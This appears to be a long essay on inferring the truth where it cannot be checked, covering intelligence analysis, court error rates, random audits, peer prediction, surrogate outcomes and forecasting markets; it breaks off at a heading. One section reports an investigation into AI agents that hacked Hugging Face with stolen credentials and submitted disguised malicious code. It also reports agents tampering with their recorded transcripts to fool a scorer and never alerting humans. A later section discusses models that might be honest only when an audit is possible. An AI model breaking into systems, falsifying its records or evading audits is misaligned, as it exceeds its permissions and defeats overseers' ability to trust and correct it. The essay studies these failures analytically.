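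The method is weak if analysts simply count the marks. In the warehouse case, the two neighbours' accounts would fill two rows of the table even if one neighbour were repeating the other. A lie that an innocent man would be slightly unlikely to tell would count as much against his innocence as a petrol can with his fingerprints on it.

Tests of the method have been discouraging. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave intelligence analysts a problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent and then averaging across analysts reduced the error by 61%. In a related 2019 study of 50 analysts, Dhami and two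 colleagues found that those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias towards a favourite theory was mixed, and there were signs that it could make judgments less consistent.

### How often courts are wrong

Nobody can check a sample of verdicts against the truth, so researchers estimate the error rate indirectly. In 2014, Samuel Gross and colleagues did this for defendants sentenced to death in the US between 1973 and 2004. Of 7,482 defendants, 117 (1.6%) were later exonerated. But lawyers and courts investigate a case much more thoroughly while the prisoner faces execution, and courts reduce many death sentences to life. The 1.6% therefore leaves out innocent people whose cases stopped receiving that attention before they could be exonerated.

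Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. Here is how it works with invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 prisoners on death row. In the first decade, courts exonerate 20 and then reduce the sentences of 500 others. In the second decade, they exonerate 10 of the remaining 480. A simple count gives 30 in 1,000, or 3%. But if the 500 had stayed under threat of execution and been exonerated at the same rate as the rest, the total would be

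1 − (980/1,000) × (470/480) = 4.0%.

With the real data, the figure after 21 years was 4.1%. Gross and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate of the share of death-sentenced defendants who are innocent, because courts probably fail to exonerate some innocent prisoners even after decades of effort. The estimate depends on most exonerations being correct, and it may not apply to lesser crimes, where far fewer people re-examine the evidence.

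Another approach compares two verdicts on the same case. In a study published in 1966, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 US criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases. If both were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, that rate of agreement would imply that each was right in 87% of cases.

But those assumptions are doubtful. If judges and juries were equally accurate and applied the same standard of proof, each should be the more lenient about equally often. Instead, the jury was more lenient than the judge would have been in 19% of cases and less lenient in only 3%. Juries may have wanted stronger proof. Judge and jury also heard the same witnesses, so a convincing liar could have fooled both. Bruce Spencer took this into account in 2007, when he used agreement in a newer set of trials to estimate jury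 accuracy. He also got 87%, but considered it a likely upper limit because judge and jury also agree when they make the same mistake.

### Investigating the agents that broke into Hugging Face

In August 2026, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face the month before. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had records that few courts ever get. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. About 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack.

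The investigators used the messages on the board to check whether their set of transcripts was complete. On their second visit they had only about 285 transcripts, so they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack, which showed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. OpenAI then gave them a much larger set. When they repeated the test, the agents in that set appeared to be responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

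In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had made the record of its actions differ from what really happened. In one, the agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL", and the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones.

The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might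 have been too harsh. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI's early account, as The Decoder reported it, was that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how its automated scorer worked. The analysts looked for stated reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants:

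| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures imply that at least 86 of the agents expressed both of the first two reasons. The analysts judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. But the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Like the lender in *Edgington*, an agent could have had more than one reason for what it did.

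The agents' actions support the investigators' conclusion better than the counts do. Each task required an agent to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The agents had worked out how to generate these flags before the attack began, so if they had wanted only the answers, they could have submitted the flags then. They kept going because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed at once. In a LessWrong discussion of the findings, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader pointed out that the benchmark's public code did contain such a check. This makes it more plausible that the agents held this mistaken belief, in whatever sense a model can believe something.

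Other evidence about motive is weaker than it appears. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. OpenAI took this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve them. But agents with easy tasks may have finished before they needed help. The percentage would then be high even if every agent was equally motivated.

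The evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules is more direct. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Across all the transcripts, the analysts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

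Concealment, which courts often treat as a sign of guilt, is harder to interpret here. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but in the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. They also seemed to have little interest in altering their written reasoning, which suggests that they weren't writing it to mislead a reader, though it may still leave out things that influenced them.

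Wijk and colleagues stand by their main conclusions but are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and could remove non-public information from the published version. Some readers on LessWrong objected that an investigation on these terms was not really independent, while another noted that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data.

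About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the model, so they could not run it again to see whether agents that knew how the scorer really worked would have left Hugging Face alone.

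## Random audits that reveal the answer later

An auditor can pick answers at random, rather than waiting for something to go wrong, and find out later whether they were correct. This is possible for answers that can't be checked until later, such as forecasts, and for answers that are too expensive to check by the thousands. If respondents don't know which answers the auditor will pick, a few audits can give them a reason to answer every question honestly.

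### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a respondent gains *G* by lying. An auditor later checks the answer with probability *p*, and a check exposes a lie with probability *q*. A liar who is caught pays a penalty *F*. Because the penalty comes later, it counts for less when the respondent decides whether to lie, so we multiply it by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A respondent who cares only about average gains and losses has no reason to lie if

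δ*pqF* ≥ *G*.

With a gain of 1, an audit rate of 2%, a detection rate of 80% and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty must be at least

1 / (0.9 × 0.02 × 0.8) = 69.4.

Delaying the audit increases the required penalty. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, an audit ten years from now requires a penalty of 179, and one 50 years from now requires about 12,000.

Mistaken audits also raise the penalty needed to deter lying. Suppose audits wrongly find a lie in 5% of honest answers. Honest respondents then risk the penalty too, so only the difference between 80% and 5% discourages lying, and the required penalty rises to 74. Some honest respondents will be penalized.

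Few respondents can lose 69 times what they stood to gain. If they can lose at most 20 times that gain, the auditor has to check 6.9% of answers instead of 2%.

### Paying only for checked answers

An auditor can also reward accuracy. Let *S* be the payment a proper scoring rule assigns to a forecast once the outcome is known. The auditor checks each forecast with probability *p*, pays *S*/*p* for the ones she checks and nothing for the rest. The average payment is *p* × *S*/*p* = *S*, so an honest forecast still earns the most on average. Decision markets use the same correction.

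The payments vary much more, however. For a given *S*, their variance is

*p* × (*S*/*p*)² − *S*² = *S*²(1 − *p*)/*p*.

At an audit rate of 1%, the variance is 99*S*², so the standard deviation is about ten times the average payment. The forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance of sunshine earns nothing 99 times out of 100. If the auditor checks her forecast, she earns 91 if the sun shone and 51 if it didn't. If she dislikes risk, she may move her forecast towards 50%, which would pay 75 in an audit whatever the weather.

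### From predictable audits to random ones

Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s as costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a firm that knows how much its project has earned and an outside investor who can find out only through a costly audit. If the firm's payment depended on an unaudited report, the firm would report whichever figure cost it least, so it has to owe a fixed sum when there is no audit. Townsend showed that, under certain assumptions, the best contract with predictable audits has the firm pay this sum when the project does well and submit to an audit when it does badly. This is much like an ordinary loan, with the audit as bankruptcy.

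He then showed that auditing every bad report can be wasteful. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 40, and the firm owes the investor 60 in the first case and 30 in the second. A firm that earned 100 keeps 40 if it tells the truth. If it claims to have earned 40, it pays 30 and keeps 70, unless an audit exposes the lie and it loses everything. If the investor audits low reports with probability *p*, the firm gains nothing on average by lying as long as 70(1 − *p*) ≤ 40, so auditing 43% of them is enough.

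Border and Sobel (1987) found in *Samurai Accountant* that the auditor can do better still by giving a rebate to people whose reports are confirmed by an audit. They modelled a tax collector, or brigands demanding tribute from a village, who did not know how much each person owned. In the example with the firm, the investor could demand all 40 after a low report and refund 30 if an audit confirms it. A liar who escapes an audit now keeps only 60, so auditing a third of low reports is enough. An honest firm with a bad year still pays 30 on average, because it pays 40 two-thirds of the time and 10 the rest.

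| Scheme | Low report, no audit | Low report, audit confirms it | Low reports audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every low report | – | pays 30 | 100% |
| Audit at random | pays 30 | pays 30 | 43% |
| Audit at random, with a rebate | pays 40 | pays 10 | 33% |

Random audits save money here because a liar who is caught loses far more than he could have gained by lying. If the law let the investor collect only the 60 that the firm owed, being caught would cost the firm nothing extra, and the investor would have to audit every low report.

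In Border and Sobel's efficient schemes, the auditor checks low reports more often than high ones and never checks the highest. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied people who dislike risk and also found that, under very general conditions, random audits with rewards for honesty work best.

These schemes depend on the auditor keeping her word. If they work, everyone tells the truth, so she knows what each audit will find but still has to pay for it, along with any rebate. She will be tempted to skip it, and if respondents expect her to, they have a reason to lie again. Border and Sobel assume she can commit herself. They also limit how much she can promise, because otherwise she could offer ever larger rewards with ever smaller probabilities, and at some point nobody would believe her.

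### Why comparing respondents can make things worse

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that rewarding respondents for agreeing with each other on unchecked answers can increase the number of trusted checks an auditor needs. An auditor with only a few trusted checks might offer such rewards in the hope of needing fewer.

The main example is a course in which students grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at something irrelevant such as its length. Suppose half of the essays are good, and a student who reads one judges it correctly 90% of the time. Two careful readers then agree on 82% of essays. If both students instead call long essays good and short ones bad, they agree on 100% without reading them.

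Some versions of peer prediction try to correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which is 50% here if half of the essays are long. Careful readers then earn 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. If we subtract 0.08 for the effort of reading, they are left with 0.24, while students who go by length earn 0.5.

Gao and colleagues prove that no method can rule the problem out if it calculates rewards only from the respondents' reports and doesn't require advance knowledge of how those reports are related. Such a method has no way to identify which feature of the essays the students are reporting. So for any such method, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting something irrelevant, particularly when that is easier to observe.

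The teacher can avoid this problem by having an assistant grade some essays. Suppose the assistant is also right 90% of the time and checks each grade with probability *p*. When the assistant checks a grade, the student earns 1 for matching the assistant, minus the 0.5 expected by chance. For unchecked grades, every student receives the same constant. Careful reading now earns 0.32*p* more than going by length, whatever the other students do, so it is worth the effort if 0.32*p* ≥ 0.08, or *p* ≥ 25%.

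If the teacher instead rewards agreement between students on the unchecked grades, careful readers still earn 0.24, but students who all go by length earn 0.5(1 − *p*). The assistant must then check at least 52% of the grades for honesty to be better for everyone. Making all the rewards ten times as large lowers the earlier threshold to 2.5% but this one only to about 38%, because the reward for going by length grows too.

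Gao and colleagues prove that paying a constant amount for unchecked answers requires no more checks than adding peer prediction. The proof covers every peer-prediction method they knew of that meets their conditions. Prelec's original payment doesn't meet them because it assumes an unlimited number of respondents. They also report that a grading system with random checks worked well over three years of a large class. The result requires a trusted assistant whose grades may contain random errors but no systematic bias. If the assistant preferred long essays, the checks would reward students for grading by length.

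### Which answers to check

The teacher in that scheme chooses which grades to check without looking at them, but she could instead look for disagreement. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) describes a proposal by Ashok Rai for distributing aid this way. If I say I am poor and my neighbour says I am rich, an official investigates and punishes whoever misreported. In the best case, the threat makes everyone honest and the official never has to investigate. But this assumes that neighbours know one another's circumstances perfectly. If they sometimes make mistakes, they can disagree even when nobody has lied.

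Checking only disagreements also misses shared errors. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions, disagree on 100, and give the same wrong answer to 45 of the rest. An auditor who can check 100 questions could settle every disagreement, but she would find none of the shared errors. If she instead picked 100 of the 1,000 questions at random, she would expect to find four or five of them, enough to show that agreement does not prove accuracy.

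When anyone who benefits from a claim might have lied, it can be best to audit all such claims at the same rate. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) consider an agency that helps everyone whose score passes a threshold, where part of the score comes from what applicants report about themselves. The agency should never audit a claim that must be true, always audit one that must be false, and give all the others an equal chance of an audit. If it audited some kinds of claim less often, applicants who lie would make those claims instead.

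If an agency audits 50 of 500 suspicious claims, for example, a liar has a 90% chance of getting the help. If the help is worth 1 and a caught liar gets nothing and pays a fine, the fine has to be at least 9 to remove the incentive to lie. Estornell and colleagues prove that equal treatment minimises this incentive, but some may remain if the agency can't impose such a fine. When the agency can help only a fixed number of applicants, the same policy is only approximately the best under their main definition of honesty.

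### What audits changed in practice

In 2003 and 2004, Benjamin Olken tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%, according to *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007). Olken randomly chose some areas, covering 283 villages, where officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The other 325 villages kept the usual chance.

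To measure how much money had gone missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, worked out what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with the villages' accounts. They also built test roads to measure how much material is lost in honest construction. On average, about 24% of the spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% was still missing in the villages that expected one.

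In the deterrence condition, Olken raised *p* almost to 1, but *q* and *F* remained small. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which seldom proved theft. Prosecutions were rare, so the main penalty was the shame of having the findings read out at a village meeting. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit, perhaps as a substitute for stealing.

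Olken also tried to get more villagers to watch, through hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. The invitations raised attendance by about 40% but had little effect on the total amount missing. They reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Olken suggests that villagers had a strong personal reason to check wages, while each could leave checking the materials to somebody else.

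In a larger experiment in Denmark, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the authorities chose at random for a thorough audit. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, announcing a high probability of future audits brought in substantial extra tax. But the study attributes Denmark's low rate of evasion mainly to reports from third parties, such as employers, which make cheating difficult. The tax office can easily compare these reports with a person's own return, so almost everyone faces a check on such income. When an answer is inaccessible, no third party can report it.

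### Audits as a training signal

The people in these experiments knew about the audits and could think about the consequences. An audit can affect a language model in training without either, because it can change the model's weights directly. Audits give developers accurate labels, but the labels arrive late and are expensive.

If every question is equally likely to be checked, developers don't need to divide rewards by *p*. They can leave the unchecked answers out of training and give ordinary rewards for the others. If they check some kinds of question more often, dividing by *p* stops those questions from counting for more in training, but it can also produce very large rewards. Training methods often cap these to prevent abrupt changes in the model's weights. A cap of 20 would reduce the forecaster's rewards of 91 and 51 to 20, so a better forecast would no longer earn a higher reward.

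Audited answers can also be noisy. On days with a 70% chance of sunshine, a forecast of 70% earns 0.09 more on average than a forecast of 100%. Because the weather varies from day to day, developers would need about 120 checked forecasts of each kind for this difference to be twice its standard error. If they check 1% of forecasts, the model has to make about 12,000 of each kind.

Developers may be tempted to use human labels for the questions that aren't audited. Suppose the evaluators always make the same mistake on some type of question, and audits reveal the truth for 2% of these questions. If the model earns 1 for matching whichever verdict is available, it averages 0.98 by repeating the mistake and 0.02 by giving the right answer. The reward for a checked answer would have to be 49 times the reward for an unchecked one for the two strategies to earn the same. Giving a constant reward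 for unchecked answers, as Gao and colleagues recommend for students, removes the incentive to repeat the mistake, but developers also lose the labels that were right.

Developers can avoid much of the wait for forecasts by asking a model about events that happened after its training text ends. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used questions from a prediction market in this way to train a model with 14 billion weights. They reported that it became about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, with better calibrated probabilities. Such training is a form of audit because the answers were already known when the developers calculated the rewards. The method requires that the prompt contain no later information, which could slip in through an updated news article.

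Developers also have to be careful about which outcomes they train on. Suppose they have 100 questions about whether different events will happen within ten years, and each event has a 30% chance of happening, spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about three events will have happened and the rest of the questions will be unresolved. A model trained on the resolved questions would learn to say yes every time. The developers could wait out the decade, or ask what will happen within one year and hope that skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones.

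### A model that expects to be checked

After training, an audit affects a model's answers only if the model takes into account that they might be checked. The deterrence condition then applies, but *G*, *F* and δ are hard to determine for a language model. Developers can retrain the model or withdraw it from use, but they don't know whether it treats either as a loss, or how it weighs a later loss against an immediate gain.

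A model that fails an audit could get fewer tasks in future. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner who has to rely on this kind of penalty. In each round, the planner gives a resource to whichever participant claims to need it most, and can't charge anyone or take the resource back. Occasional audits reveal how much the winner really needed it, and participants who exaggerate do worse in later rounds. Dai and colleagues show that the number of audits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so their bound for a million rounds is twice their bound for a thousand. The penalty works because participants want the resource in later rounds too, so it wouldn't deter a model that doesn't care about future tasks.

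A model that expects a check may also try to defeat it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so some looked for ways to tamper with them. Successful tampering lowers *q* in the deterrence condition, so developers need to keep the audit's evidence where the model can't alter it.

### Questions that no audit can reach

If nobody can ever find out the answer to a question, its audit probability *p* is zero. The expected penalty for lying is then zero, however large *F* is, and a payment of *S*/*p* is undefined. Townsend similarly notes that in his model, if there is no limit to how badly a liar can suffer, the auditor can make audits as rare as she likes, but nothing discourages cheating if she never audits. Estornell and colleagues prove that, without audits, the agency can remove the incentive to lie only by ignoring what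 applicants say about themselves.

A respondent might still answer such a question honestly if it couldn't tell which questions can be audited. Olckers and Walsh describe a grading scheme that relies on this. The teacher marks a few assignments and gives them to every student to grade, mixed in with the others. Since the students don't know which assignments the teacher has marked, they have a reason to grade all of them honestly.

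The same trick may work on a model if auditable and unauditable questions look alike. Suppose half the questions are auditable, and developers check 4% of those. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds faces a 2% chance of an audit on each question, so the penalty of 69 from the first example is enough. Now suppose it can guess the kind correctly 90% of the time. When a question looks unauditable, the chance of an audit is only 0.4%, so the penalty has to be 347. No penalty is large enough if the model can always tell which questions are unauditable.

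A model can identify many inaccessible questions from their wording alone. For example, it can distinguish a question about tomorrow's temperature, which can be checked by tomorrow night, from one about Onkalo in the year 90,000, which can't be checked while any of the model's developers are alive. Questions about the past are harder to classify because lost evidence sometimes reappears. In 1998 a file of papers about Neptune's discovery, missing from the Royal Greenwich Observatory for decades, was found in Chile. But a faint chance that somebody will find a decisive letter about Adams and Challis adds very little to *p*.

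If a model can tell which questions might be audited, its honesty on questions that nobody can check depends on how it generalises from the ones that might be. A model that is always honest and a model that is honest only when an audit is possible earn the same rewards in training, much like the two kinds of agent in Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect labels. Developers could try to distinguish them with a withheld-answer test, in which they tell a model that nobody will ever check its answers to certain questions, even though they already know the correct answers. A drop in accuracy on those questions would be a warning sign. If accuracy didn't drop, the model might be honest without audits, or it might not have believed the developers.

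## Consequences that lie beyond any observation window

In nine years, anyone with the right records will be able to find out how a job-training programme affected its participants' employment over that time. But officials who must decide this year whether to fund the programme can't wait that long, and neither can developers who want to reward a model next month for predicting the result. They can instead estimate the outcome from early results, or pay people for forecasts in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome.

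### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

A surrogate is an early outcome that stands in for a later one, as tumour size does for a cancer patient's survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several surrogates using two data sets. One comes from an experiment that is too recent to show the long-term outcome. The other is older and includes both the surrogates and the long-term outcome, but doesn't have to show who received the treatment. Researchers use the older data to estimate how the surrogates predict the long-term outcome, then use that relationship to predict the outcome for everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index, and the average difference in the index between treated and untreated people is the estimated long-term effect.

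Let *W* be the treatment, *S* the surrogates, *X* what researchers knew about each person beforehand, and *Y* the long-term outcome. Let *P* be E for people in the experiment and O for people in the older data. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Besides random assignment or something equivalent, the method needs two assumptions:

- Surrogacy: *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*, *P* = E. The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates, so once we know a person's surrogates, learning whether they had the treatment doesn't improve our prediction.
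- Comparability: *P* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. The old relation still holds, so people with the same surrogates and background have the same prospects in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers put that result aside and tried to predict it from early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They used data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California as the older data.

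| Quarters of early records | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index's estimate for nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The middle column shows the prediction if we assume the early effect will last. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which describes industry practice, calls this kind of estimate an "autosurrogate". In Riverside, the estimate after six quarters was nearly twice the real figure because the effect later faded.

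Some of the index's success is automatic, since the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine years. But it also did well on the part that nobody had yet observed, predicting an effect of 5.0 points over the other 30 quarters, when the real effect was 5.3. However, the researchers needed the nine-year result to tell that six quarters were enough and one was not.

They could also use that result to test the assumptions. With six quarters of records, they found no sign that the surrogacy assumption was false, but the comparability assumption failed. Long-term employment in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than the same surrogates would predict elsewhere. This may have done little harm, because an error that is equal for treated and untreated people cancels out when we subtract one group's average from the other's.

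Without the long-term result, the data can't show whether the assumptions are true. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of records were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. They propose building a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies. Nobody can do this for Onkalo, because no older repository has records of both its first decades and its state 100,000 years later.

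### A surrogate that improved while patients died

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that heart attacks often leave patients with extra heartbeats, which can develop into a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Suppressing the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether it did.

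According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped the comparison after an average of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo, and 3.6 times as likely to die of a rhythm disturbance. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* confirms that the drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats. A trial of another drug also ended early because of higher mortality.

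The count of extra beats failed as a surrogate for deaths because the drugs could cause fatal rhythm disturbances, which the count did not measure. An index based on that count would have predicted fewer deaths.

A surrogate can mislead even if the treatment affects the outcome only through that surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unobserved may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, keen users of a website spend more time on it and are also more likely to renew their subscriptions. In older data, some renewals caused by keenness would then appear to be caused by the extra time. A redesign that keeps people on the site longer without making them keener would bring fewer renewals than an index based on those data predicts.

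Using a surrogate as a training signal makes such failures more likely. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them probably often bought the product. But clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in buying. If developers rewarded a model for clicks, training would favour clickbait whenever it got more clicks, and clicks would stop predicting sales. Adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website, would help until the model learned to raise both.

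### How well people forecast the distant future

Skilled forecasters are another option, but there is little evidence about how accurate they are over long periods. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for old forecasts covering ten years or more. He found few that anyone could score with confidence, because many were vague and most came without probabilities.

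Philip Tetlock and colleagues had a better set of forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier than most to forecast far ahead. Accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no initial advantage.

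More recently, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts on threats such as pandemics and AI, and others were "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

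Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines language models' scores on three benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had given these results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If the three results were independent, they would count heavily against the superforecasters. But a single mistake about the general pace of AI could explain all three, so 38 resolved questions may provide far fewer than 38 independent tests. They also cover only about three years, which is a weak basis for judging forecasts about the rest of the century.

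In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that better forecasting may help only with plans for the next one to five years. They recommend paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts on questions that nobody can score in time.

### Predicting another panel's median

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) develop this form of peer prediction in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster's reward falls with the square of the distance between her forecast and the other team's median.

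Suppose three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They might all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains an equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always models carefully, and everyone expects careful modelling to lead to the same answer.

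In their more general model, each forecaster obtains an independent estimate whose errors average to zero. Forecasting honestly is then the best policy, and the median of many forecasts is close to the truth. But this assumption rules out a shared error. If everyone's estimate is 100 million too low, both medians are too low and nobody loses money.

A forecaster also has a reason to ignore evidence that she thinks the other team hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

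In a test of the method, 1,284 people answered ten questions about topics such as the weather and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second could win prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third received no reward for accuracy. The groups' median scores on the main measure, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. On a measure that used each person's full range of forecasts, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

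This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so predicting their forecasts was a way of predicting the facts. If the answer won't arrive in time to award such a prize, the panel can't have that incentive, and its members would have to predict another panel.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues paid two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters to predict each other's forecasts. The teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change that number. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, while the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 had died by late September. Nobody could check the policy rankings as directly, and the teams' agreement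 doesn't rule out a shared error in those too. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their real belief.

### Settling a market on its final forecast

Prediction markets normally pay out when an event happens or fails to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the event with a late participant's forecast. Participants arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the previous forecast was *q*, a participant changes it to *q*′, and the final forecast is *r*, she earns

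*r* ln(*q*′/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*′)/(1 − *q*)).

For example, if she raises the forecast from 50% to 70% and the market closes at 80%, she earns 0.17. If it closes at 50%, she loses 0.09.

She might try to influence the final forecast by exaggerating. To prevent this, the market pays the last *k* participants a flat fee, so at least *k* people with evidence of their own come between her forecast and the one that determines her payment. If each person's evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, the formula in the paper implies that 45 later participants are enough to keep the final forecast she expects within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, 11 are enough.

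Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are an equilibrium when *k* is large enough. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything beyond the flat fees. The proof assumes that all participants start with the same probabilities and that their evidence is independent given the true answer. With enough independent evidence, the final participant's forecast will probably be close to the truth.

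Suppose 100 engineers forecast whether the Onkalo nuclear waste repository will leak, and all of them rely on the same faulty groundwater model. If they treat one another's forecasts as separate evidence, they will become more confident in the same mistake. An engineer who discovers the fault can lose money by correcting the forecast, unless later participants accept her correction.

Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the market on its final prices, which later proved right 75% of the time. The traders had expected the real results to determine their payments, so this isn't evidence for self-resolving markets. The paper also warns that a conventional market settled on its own prices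 is a bubble with no underlying value.

Keeping a market open longer would tie it more closely to the facts. If a market about the year 2100 closed in 2060, its last participants would have seen decades of relevant events. But its first participants would have to wait decades for their money.

### A reading course and jobs at forty

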